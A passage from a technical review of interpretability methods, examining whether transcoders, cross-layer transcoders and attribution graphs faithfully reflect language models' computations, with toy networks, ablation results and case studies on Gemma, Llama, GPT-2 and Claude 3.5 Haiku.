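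A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, so one can compute the alignment of any subset of them. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the original layer. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features together reached about 0.05. Results were similar in the later layers of other Gemma 3 models, except for the last few layers.

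No transcoder with so few active features could reach an alignment close to 1, so 0.3 is better than it looks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept an equal number of the original layer's most active neurons, the alignment in late layers was only 0.1 to 0.2 higher, which they report is most of the way to the best possible value. It is more worrying that almost all of the transcoder's match with the layer's response to small changes comes from the features that match neurons. The other features can help to reproduce the output on normal text, but an arrow through one of them is weak evidence about the original layer.

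The test uses the Jacobian of the whole layer, so it does not assume that neurons are the right units. If the layer's main computations used combinations of neurons and the transcoder had found them, the features for those combinations should have aligned well. But the test covers only very small changes, and it does not capture the jump in activation when a JumpReLU feature switches on.

### Repeated runs and starting points

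Shabalin and Piotrowski also applied Paulo and Belrose's test of agreement between runs to pairs of transcoders on layer 22. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in the other run. The transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, here 64.

| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
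| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the stable features were neuron features. In the largest, 48% were, and only about 2% of the dictionary was stable. Making the dictionary 30 times larger barely doubled the number of stable features, which ended up close to the number of signed neurons in the layer (20,480).

The finding that stable features are mostly neuron features holds for TopK transcoders, but not for all transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU transcoders, and one transcoder of this type, with 262,000 features, had about 67,000 stable features but only about 13,000 neuron features in total. Most of its stable features therefore do not match neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what those features represent.

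The starting weights show a similar split. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training left much of the original randomness in place. Neuron features had moved almost completely away from their starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder checked, most live features, including non-neuron ones, had moved a long way.

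Initialization can determine what kind of features a dictionary learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders with neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead features. The loss therefore does little to distinguish between two very different sets of features.

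Even a substitute with the same architecture as the original layer may not recover its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a substitute, with the same number of neurons, to reproduce the output of layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in it. When the substitute had a quarter as many neurons, the match rate fell to 6.3%.

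One neuron in the original layer fires on an opening parenthesis in an aside and has no match in the quarter-size copy. The copy has a neuron that fires on an opening parenthesis before a citation, but it pushes the output the wrong way along the original neuron's direction. The copy gets the right overall effect mainly from neurons for other punctuation, especially one for dashes. A graph of the copy would trace the effect to these other neurons, even though a parenthesis neuron produces it in the original.

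### Are neurons the true units?

These results make neurons look like a better basis for explanation than most researchers had assumed, but Korznikov and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of their sparse language model, whose 8,192 neurons mostly have clear meanings. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for "again" or "in" after "together", and for expressions of time after "upon".

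If ordinary language models compress a sparser computation in this way, a transcoder feature that copies a neuron is faithful to the layer but still mixes several concepts. Olah therefore treats faithfulness and simplicity as separate goals. An unfaithful transcoder gives false explanations, and a faithful but complicated one makes true explanations harder to find.

Transcoders identify some concepts that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that feature. It did for 75.6% of the pairs, compared with 0% for the best single neurons. The gap was smaller in a Qwen model, at 21.7% against 0.6%.

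In another example, a prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 respond to the word. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One transcoder has features that respond only to "red", and their decoder directions are roughly combinations of a few of these neurons and related ones. For one feature, a weighted sum of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the decoder direction, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

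At moderate levels of activation, transcoder features also have more consistent meanings than neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model uses the word-pair and colour features. A feature can reliably detect a concept even if the layer never processes that concept as a unit.

### Removing the features for addition

Slopes are indirect evidence of what matters for behaviour, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also removed features in a case where researchers already knew the relevant neurons. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had found 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition and write to a small region of activation space. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features of an existing transcoder that write most strongly to the same region and subtracted their contributions from the layer's output. Accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%,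 compared with 23.6% when they removed the 28 neurons.

They present this as evidence that neuron features do the causal work, but the detailed results are less clear.

| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 features that match neurons less well | No noticeable change |
| The 63 features that match neurons well | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
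| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 weaker features are artifacts of incomplete training. Yet removing them along with the other 63 lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so a feature that seems irrelevant when removed by itself can matter in combination with others. Perhaps the two groups' outputs overlap, so the model can still do addition when it loses only the weaker group.

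The selection method also makes a large drop likely, because removing any set of features that accounts for most of what the layer writes to this region would damage addition, whether or not the features respond to the right inputs. The better evidence for the 63 features is that their activations across pairs of numbers closely follow those of the matching neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78.

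The study as a whole covers dense models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. It provides little evidence about cross-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two and found that the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to neurons, but they treat this result as preliminary.

### How far the match extends around a sentence

A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes around one input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied larger regions of activations around a sentence. They paraphrased sentences at three levels, from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the text. For each sentence, they recorded a layer's activations on the paraphrases and took the smallest box that contained them all.

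They first measured how stable the features are. Within each box, they searched for the activations that changed the 20 most active features the most. They measured overlap as the number of features in both the original and changed sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. For transcoders on four open models, the average overlap across layers was 0.57 to 0.79 with one-word changes and 0.31 to 0.54 with full rewrites. If both sets have 20 features, about 15 to 18 remain after a one-word change and about 9 to 14 after a rewrite.

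This does not show that the transcoders are wrong. The search is for the worst case, and a box contains combinations of activations that none of the paraphrases produced. The original model can also change its computation when the wording changes. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so we should expect some changes in its features. Perfect stability would not prove faithfulness either, because a substitute whose features never changed would have an overlap of 1 whatever the model did.

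Their second measure compares the transcoder with the layer directly. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to its layer on a region if, for every input in the region, each coordinate of its output is within δ of the layer's. In the absolute-value example, a region around p might also contain (0, 1, 1). For that input, the layer returns (0, 1, 1), but the memorising transcoder with the made-up numbers returns (0, 0.4, 0.4), so δ must be at least 0.6. This test would therefore detect a memorising feature that a comparison at p alone would miss.

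Testing individual inputs gives only a lower limit on the gap. Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to prove an upper limit. Their software passes the whole region at once through both the layer and the transcoder, replacing each nonlinear function with a linear approximation plus a margin of error large enough to cover the difference. The limit holds for every point in the region, though the true gap may be much smaller.

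In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. The largest differences found by search grew along with the proven limits, so loose approximations alone don't explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than SAEs, which only have to reconstruct their input.

Training can reduce the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of its error across the whole region. The median proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, though the SAE reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately. The new limit was still about 50, which is too loose to rule out much when the typical region extended only about 0.7 from its centre in any coordinate. Across the training methods they tried, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top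 20 throughout the region.

These guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. Extending them to a whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the region verified for the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified regions are still about five times too small for this.

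## How cross-layer features can skip intermediate steps

A cross-layer transcoder can misdescribe what happens between layers as well as within a layer, whereas a per-layer transcoder's errors are confined to single layers. This is because a cross-layer feature that reads at layer 3 may write directly to the MLP output of layer 12. If the original model needed the layers in between to produce that contribution, the graph shows a single edge and omits the intermediate steps.

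### When one feature for several layers is correct

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers act almost like one wide layer, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point out that a network with more layers than a computation has steps could easily spread one step over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition.

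Suppose layers 1 and 2 both read a number x that comes from the input, and each writes 0.5 × ReLU(x) along the same direction. PLTs need one feature per layer to describe this, while a CLT needs only a single feature that reads x and writes half of ReLU(x) to each layer. The CLT's description is better because layer 2 uses nothing that layer 1 computed.

Models also repeat information. In many of them the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and since normalisation divides by this norm, old information fades unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues saw how this affects graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". The PLT graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaced them all with features at layer 1, and the average path from input to output was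 2.3 edges long instead of 3.7. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be cut off by a missing feature.

But the PLT graph also contains Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

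### Cutting the handoff between layers

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, distinguishes cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit, in which one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer transforms it. The cleanest test is to remove the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input while leaving it in place for the rest of the network. This changes nothing in the ReLU(x) example, but it breaks the result of a multi-step circuit because the later layer no longer receives the intermediate result.

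Lange and colleagues also offer a quicker check. They take it as unambiguous evidence of separate steps if the earlier and later layers write along nearly perpendicular directions. That seems too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature's direction often drifts substantially from layer to layer in crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Two layers could therefore do the same job in parallel and write the result along different directions.

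The size of a feature's decoders in different layers is not a reliable guide to whether those layers share a computation either. *fmxcoders* reports that the decoder norms of standard crosscoders are spread evenly over the layers, yet only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. This finding applies only loosely to CLT features, because they always read at one layer, but it shows that a wide spread of decoders need not reflect a shared computation.

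Amplification is a borderline case. If each Copenhagen feature responds to the one before it, cutting the connection between two of them weakens the signal, so by this test the chain has several steps. But the steps all have the same content, and merging them does little harm unless someone intervenes in a middle layer.

### A network with a known intermediate step

To see whether CLTs really skip steps, Lange and colleagues built a network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for inputs that are each 1 or −1, using two MLP layers with residual connections. The first layer has four neurons:

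e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0; if a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both XORs are true. Every variable has its own direction in the stream, so an experimenter can change each one separately.

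If a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we remove e from the stream before the second layer reads it, the second layer computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1), so the output falls to 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each match one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and set the intermediate results and the final output directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and set the matching intermediate results to zero. Only one feature is active when the whole expression is true, while two or three are active when it is false, with contributions to the final output that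 cancel.

A graph built on this CLT connects the inputs to the output through a single feature. It has no arrow from e to i, so it implies that removing e leaves the output at 1. A PLT trained on the same network did not have this problem. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and they fired only when both XORs were true.

Suppressing the CLT's own feature would not expose the error. For the input above, that feature writes e, g and i, so without it the CLT outputs 0. Deleting the feature's first-layer writes from the original network removes e and g, and the output is again 0. The outputs match even though the CLT has no second step. To find the missing step, an experimenter has to intervene on e separately, which the graph gives no reason to do.

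The same example shows why steering with cross-layer features is awkward. If an experimenter subtracts the feature's writes at both layers during one forward pass, its effect on i is counted twice. Removing e and g already brings i to 0, and subtracting the feature's direct write of 1 then takes i to −1. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once, beforehand, and fixing the layers' outputs at those values.

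### Does a different route matter if the answers agree?

One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, such as values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, since two models can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

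The toy network supports this reply better than one might expect. Consider a tidier lookup table with four features, one for each true input. The feature for the input above computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others do the same with the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both reversed. The sum of the four equals the network's output for every input with values between −1 and 1, including fractions. They differ only outside this range. For example, at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network's output is 1 and the table's is 0. Removing e distinguishes the two on an ordinary input.

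Another reader thought a faithful one-layer CLT must be possible, since one layer is enough for the task. Lange disagreed, because the network takes two steps and a CLT is supposed to show how the network solved the task as well as reconstruct its activations.

### Why training can favour the shortcut

The sparsity penalty favors features that write to many layers, because it depends on the length of each feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes to four layers with a decoder vector of length 1 in each, the concatenated length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer with a decoder vector of length 1 have a total length of 4. For N layers, the lengths are √N for one feature and N for separate features, so a feature that is already active can take over work in later layers with a smaller penalty than separate features would add.

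This comparison treats the penalty as proportional to length. The tanh in the penalty makes the discount larger for strongly active features, because each one adds at most λ to the loss however much it writes. CLTs that keep a fixed number of features active have no such penalty, so nothing discourages extra decoders. The method of Zhuo and colleagues may even favor them, because it ranks features by activation times joint decoder length. A feature that writes to more layers is therefore more likely to be selected.

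Shortcuts require more features. Ameisen and colleagues show that no single feature can detect that two input numbers sum to 5. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so a feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A one-step substitute for a general rule therefore has to be a lookup table, with different features covering different cases.

The penalty, however, depends on the number of active features, not on the size of the table. If we extend the toy task to ten XOR pairs, the original design needs 21 neurons, while the table needs 1,024 features for the true cases. A true input activates 11 of the neurons but only one of these features, so the table looks very sparse by this measure. A real dictionary can hold only a limited number of such tables, and the training text contains only a limited number of the cases. Skipping should therefore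 be most common where a few cases cover most of the data, as with memorised passages and stock phrases. Lange and colleagues accept that larger problems may force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. CLT graphs of language models do contain some, such as the state in a circuit that goes from a city to the capital of its state.

The penalty may not fully explain the toy result either. Features that copied the five original neurons would average 1.25 active per input, because each XOR is true half the time and both are true a quarter of the time. The CLT with the eight-feature table averaged about two. The comparison is rough, because the researchers tuned the penalty to reach that number and rescaled the activations before training, but it suggests the shortcut was also easier to learn.

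### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model in full, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, training the PLTs jointly to make the comparison fair. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

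Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has a different profile, with the most activity in its middle layers. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of active features correlates at 0.85 with how hard each layer is to reconstruct. Early layers have more active features than their difficulty would suggest (13.8 at layer 3, almost as many as at the peak), and the last layers have very few, although they are not especially easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both facts to how easily early layers can write to later ones.

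An uneven distribution of active features across layers is a reason to look more closely, but it can't show that a CLT has skipped a step, because correctly merging a feature shared by ten layers also moves active features from late layers to early ones.

The second sign comes from attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. Lange and colleagues compared an existing CLT with existing PLTs on a mixture of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. (They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) For each layer n, they computed the share of the graph's positive edge weight that came from features in layers 0 to n. With PLTs, this share rose roughly in a straight line. With the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and almost all of the weight came from the first two layers.

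This difference is large, but the measure exaggerates it. A CLT edge assigns all of a feature's writes to the layer where the feature reads. If a model detects a concept at layer 1 and repeats it in 20 later layers, the CLT curve places all of those writes at layer 1, while the PLT curve spreads them across the layers. The two dictionaries also came from different projects, so their training differed in other ways.

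In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, PLTs had no clear advantage over CLTs. Both matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well. PLTs better matched the size of those responses one layer after the perturbation, but errors in the largest PLTs built up slightly faster over several layers.

### Two accounts of a software licence

The most concrete case is the MIT licence, a short legal text that appears in many software projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The model may only have memorised the text, or it may also use general rules of grammar.

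The PLT graph suggests both. At the word "or", one group of late features promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together, the two groups single out "sell". The verb-list features take input directly from the verbs in the text, while the "sell" features depend on others that respond to "and/or" and to the context of software licences. Some direct connections from the words of the licence may supply the memorised part.

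The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. An analyst who saw only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word from memory. Lange and colleagues searched the CLT graph for a counterpart to the verb-list group and found none.

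They then checked whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence. The features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features negatively changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same features were active in an invented licence with different wording, where the same steering made the model favour words such as "publishing" and "printing".

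The features' activations on new text are good evidence that they detect something general. The steering result is weaker evidence, because these late features directly promote present-tense verbs. Pushing against them would make such verbs less likely even if the model rarely used the features as a step in its own computation. The decisive experiment would disrupt the verb-list information inside the original model while leaving the memorised cues alone.

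Lange and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known true circuit, they can't rule out that the model really does use a shallow lookup table. In that case, the CLT graph would be right and the intermediate structure in the PLT graphs would be an artifact. One reader objected that the example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features, and said that more case studies were on the way. He also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest for a lookup table.

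### Changing what the penalty rewards

Lange and colleagues think the most promising change is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoders instead of taking their joint length. Four decoders of length 1 would then count as 4, the same as four separate features. Lindsey and colleagues had used this sum in their crosscoders, but noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. The change would therefore probably make CLTs look worse on the usual measures.

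Jakob Hansen, who has trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, tried the sum and saw little difference in how active features spread over the layers. The sum also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the setting c inside the tanh harder to choose.

The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. Here is the penalty, in units of λ, for covering four layers with decoders of length 1.

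| c × activation | One feature, joint length | One feature, summed lengths | Four separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |

The sum almost removes the discount for weakly active features. For strongly active ones, the tanh has already levelled off, so doubling the length inside it changes almost nothing. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and adding the results would give 3.05, the same as for four features. Hansen instead suggests adding a loss term on the decoder lengths themselves.

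Lange and colleagues also propose limiting each feature to a window of nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would cut the number of layer-to-layer decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, greatly reducing the compute needed for training. Lindsey and colleagues tried windows in crosscoders and found that they performed about as well as smaller, windowless crosscoders that took the same compute to train. A window would prevent the longest jumps, but it wouldn't have helped in the toy network, where the skipped step is in the next layer.

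Two other proposals act on the features directly. Penalizing uneven numbers of active features across layers would push a CLT to use its later layers, but it could also make the CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does little. Rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons at each layer would keep the CLT closer to the original computation. This reward would probably affect cross-layer features most, because the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least in the two CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. It would also build in the assumption that neurons are the right units.

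## Causes missing from the graph

An attribution graph can lack a cause either because no feature in the dictionary represents it or because the method doesn't record that kind of influence. A graph that only skips an intermediate step can still start from the right causes. A missing cause does the most damage when it affects several variables in the graph, because the graph may then have an arrow between two variables that have no effect on each other.

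In causal inference, a set of variables is causally sufficient if it contains every common cause of two or more of its members. For example, falling air pressure lowers the needle of a barometer and also brings storms. Someone who records only the needle and the storms will find that one predicts the other and may draw an arrow between them, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. The unrecorded air pressure is a hidden common cause, or latent confounder. A missing cause that affects only one variable does less harm, because the analyst can treat it as noise.

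Every activation in a neural network is visible, so the tokens, neurons and attention weights together are causally sufficient, but a chosen set of features may not be. In an attribution graph, a hidden common cause is something the network computes and uses but no feature represents.

### A false arrow from a correlated feature

Suppose a layer takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs A. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The dictionary has a feature for B but none for A. (Real features can't be negative, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) The best linear prediction of the output from B is 0.95 × B, which explains 0.95² = 90.25% of the variance and leaves 9.75% as error.

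On a prompt where A is 2 and B is 1.8, the graph has an edge of 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.71 from B to the output and an edge of 0.29 from the error node. These add up to the layer's output of 2. If we set B to 0, the graph predicts an output of 0.29, but the original layer still outputs 2 because it doesn't use B.

The layer's input contains both A and B, so a transcoder could have learned a feature for A, whereas in the barometer case nobody recorded the air pressure. But suppose the layer also writes a second, much larger output that does depend on B. The transcoder then needs a feature for B anyway, and adding a separate one for A would lower the average squared error by less than 0.1. If the penalty for another active feature is larger than that, training leaves A out. A dictionary with no spare features would also leave A out, even without a penalty.

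A strong correlation also makes the gap harder to notice. If the correlation were 0.5, the error would hold 75% of the variance, and the analyst would know that something important was missing. At 0.99 it would hold only 2%.

These correlations come from the transcoder's training text. If nearly all the legal text in it is formal, the transcoder can use a feature for formal style where the network uses a variable for legal topics. The resulting edge gives correct values for an ordinary contract but incorrect ones for a contract written in slang.

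The choice of training data can also exclude a whole class of inputs. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activations at some layer are more than 20 times the average size, and almost all of these are the first token of a sequence. They also discard these tokens in evaluation, so their reconstruction figures don't measure how the transcoder performs on them.

### What error nodes leave unexplained

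An error node is a partial safeguard against missing causes. It has edges to all the later features it influences, so the graph at least shows that they share an unexplained source. But an error node has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what influenced it.

Suppose a token switches on a variable U that the dictionary lacks. Layer 5 writes U to the residual stream, where it adds 0.6 to one later feature and 0.8 to another. The graph shows an error node at layer 5 with edges of 0.6 and 0.8 to these features. It has no edge from the token to the error node, which implies that the token has no effect on the two features through this route. But replacing the token in the original model would lower both. If layer 6 writes U again, the graph has a second error node that appears unrelated to the first.

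Much of the influence in a typical graph comes from error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues' four CLTs had replacement scores of about 0.6, which means that roughly 40% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. Errors supplied only about a tenth of the direct input to an average node, but their share grows as influence is traced back through more nodes. If every node got a tenth of its input from errors, they would account for about 41% of the influence traced back through five nodes.

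Individual prompts can be much worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features for refusal at the end of the prompt, but they could not trace what had activated those features. They think the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data. Explanations of refusals are most useful for prompts like this one, where someone is trying to avoid a refusal.

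Earlier circuits built from SAE features had the same weakness. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took roughly 1,500. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a behavioural match of only 0.21.

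Removing the errors also gives later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so the disruption does not prove that the errors contain missing variables. The evidence on this point is mixed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reviews Gurnee's (2024) finding that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this difference disappeared when the changes pointed from one real activation toward another instead of in a random direction.

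Engels and colleagues studied the errors of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the original activation vector to the SAE's error. Depending on the SAE, this map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was even more predictable, at 70% to 95%. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The errors therefore have regular structure, and a graph that gives them no inputs leaves out regular dependencies.

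They then split each error into the part that the linear map predicts and the remainder. New SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed their target less well and learned less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. This suggests that the predictable part contains more of the features that a larger dictionary could learn. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. In the middle layers they examined, the remainder stayed about the same size in larger SAEs with the same number of active features. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will shrink error nodes but not eliminate them.

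These results may not fully apply to transcoders, whose errors also include failures to imitate the layer's nonlinear function. The size of an error also doesn't show how much it matters, since Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron-based replacement models had larger errors than transcoders but matched the original model's predictions better.

### Why a head attended where it did

Fixing the attention patterns removes another set of causes from the graph. In the worked example of backward tracing, a head with an attention weight of 0.5 produced an edge of 0.4. Suppose another feature raised that weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Without the feature, the edge would be 0.08, and every other edge through this head between the same two positions would shrink by the same factor. The feature is a common cause of all those effects, but the graph has no arrow for its influence on the attention weight.

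For some prompts this omission removes the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which it made their graphs "essentially useless". One of their examples is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" straight to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it copied from that position. Researchers already knew that in simple models this happens because an attention head attends to the word that followed the previous "Aunt".

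*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method to cover attention. A head's attention weights come from scores of the form qᵀWk, where q is the residual stream vector at the position that attends (the query), k is the residual stream vector at the position it attends to (the key), and W is the head's fixed matrix. A softmax turns the scores for all key positions into weights that add up to 1.

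Because the score is linear in q and in k, it splits into contributions from pairs of features. If q is 2v₁ plus an error e, and k is 1.5v₂ plus an error e′, the score is

3v₁ᵀWv₂ + 2v₁ᵀWe′ + 1.5eᵀWv₂ + eᵀWe′

The first term is the feature pair's contribution, and the other three involve errors. The real calculation has many features on each side, plus a constant term. The analyst ranks the pairs by the size of their contributions to see which combinations made the head attend.

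The analyst also needs to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoders because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each route passes through at most one head. They can then calculate each head's share of an edge.

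In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' key vectors, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" led to the features that evaluate the statement, and nothing about those source features explained the different answers. The answers differed because one group of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another group did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query vectors of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original kind of graph would have shown an analyst the right nodes, but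 not how the model arrives at its answer.

The evidence consists of a few case studies on one model, but the interventions make it fairly strong for those cases. The method itself has several limits:

- It explains scores, but the weights depend on competition between positions. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the second score to 3 cuts the first weight to 0.27, although nothing about the first score has changed. The method can decompose every score, but analysts still have to find the important competitors by hand.
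- Errors count twice. If features supply 90% of what a head reads at each of the two positions, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score.
- Edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, because SAEs do not replace the MLP's computation as transcoders do. These edges may hold only for very small changes around the prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the two alternatives they tried accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

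Error nodes also limit how far back the method can trace causes. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the researchers found that heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. They could not fully trace how the model determined which answer was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Others have tried to give attention its own sparse units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Combined with transcoders on a two-layer model, Lorsa recovered the copying circuit from the Sally example, but the model was too simple to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since applied Lorsa and transcoders together to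 Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool for these graphs that lists the feature pairs behind each attention unit, but it gives no scores for the graphs.

It may be better to look for the units directly in the space shared by queries and keys than to choose them after training a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits this space into a few low-dimensional parts with recognisable meanings, such as the category a word belongs to. A head's score is high when the query and key align within one of these parts. This avoids a long list of feature pairs, but an analyst would still have to connect the parts to the nodes of an attribution graph.

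### Features that stayed off

Attribution graphs normally contain only active features. An inactive feature can still be part of the explanation if something had to suppress it. Ameisen and colleagues describe such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. If this happens when the model doesn't know the answer, the model may make one up.

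Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 1 by default and −1.5 from a feature for a famous name. Its total input is −0.5, so it stays off and doesn't appear in the graph. Without the famous name, its activation would be 1, and it might lower the answer's score by 2. In that case, the famous name raises the answer's score by 2 by keeping this feature off, but the graph has no path for this effect.

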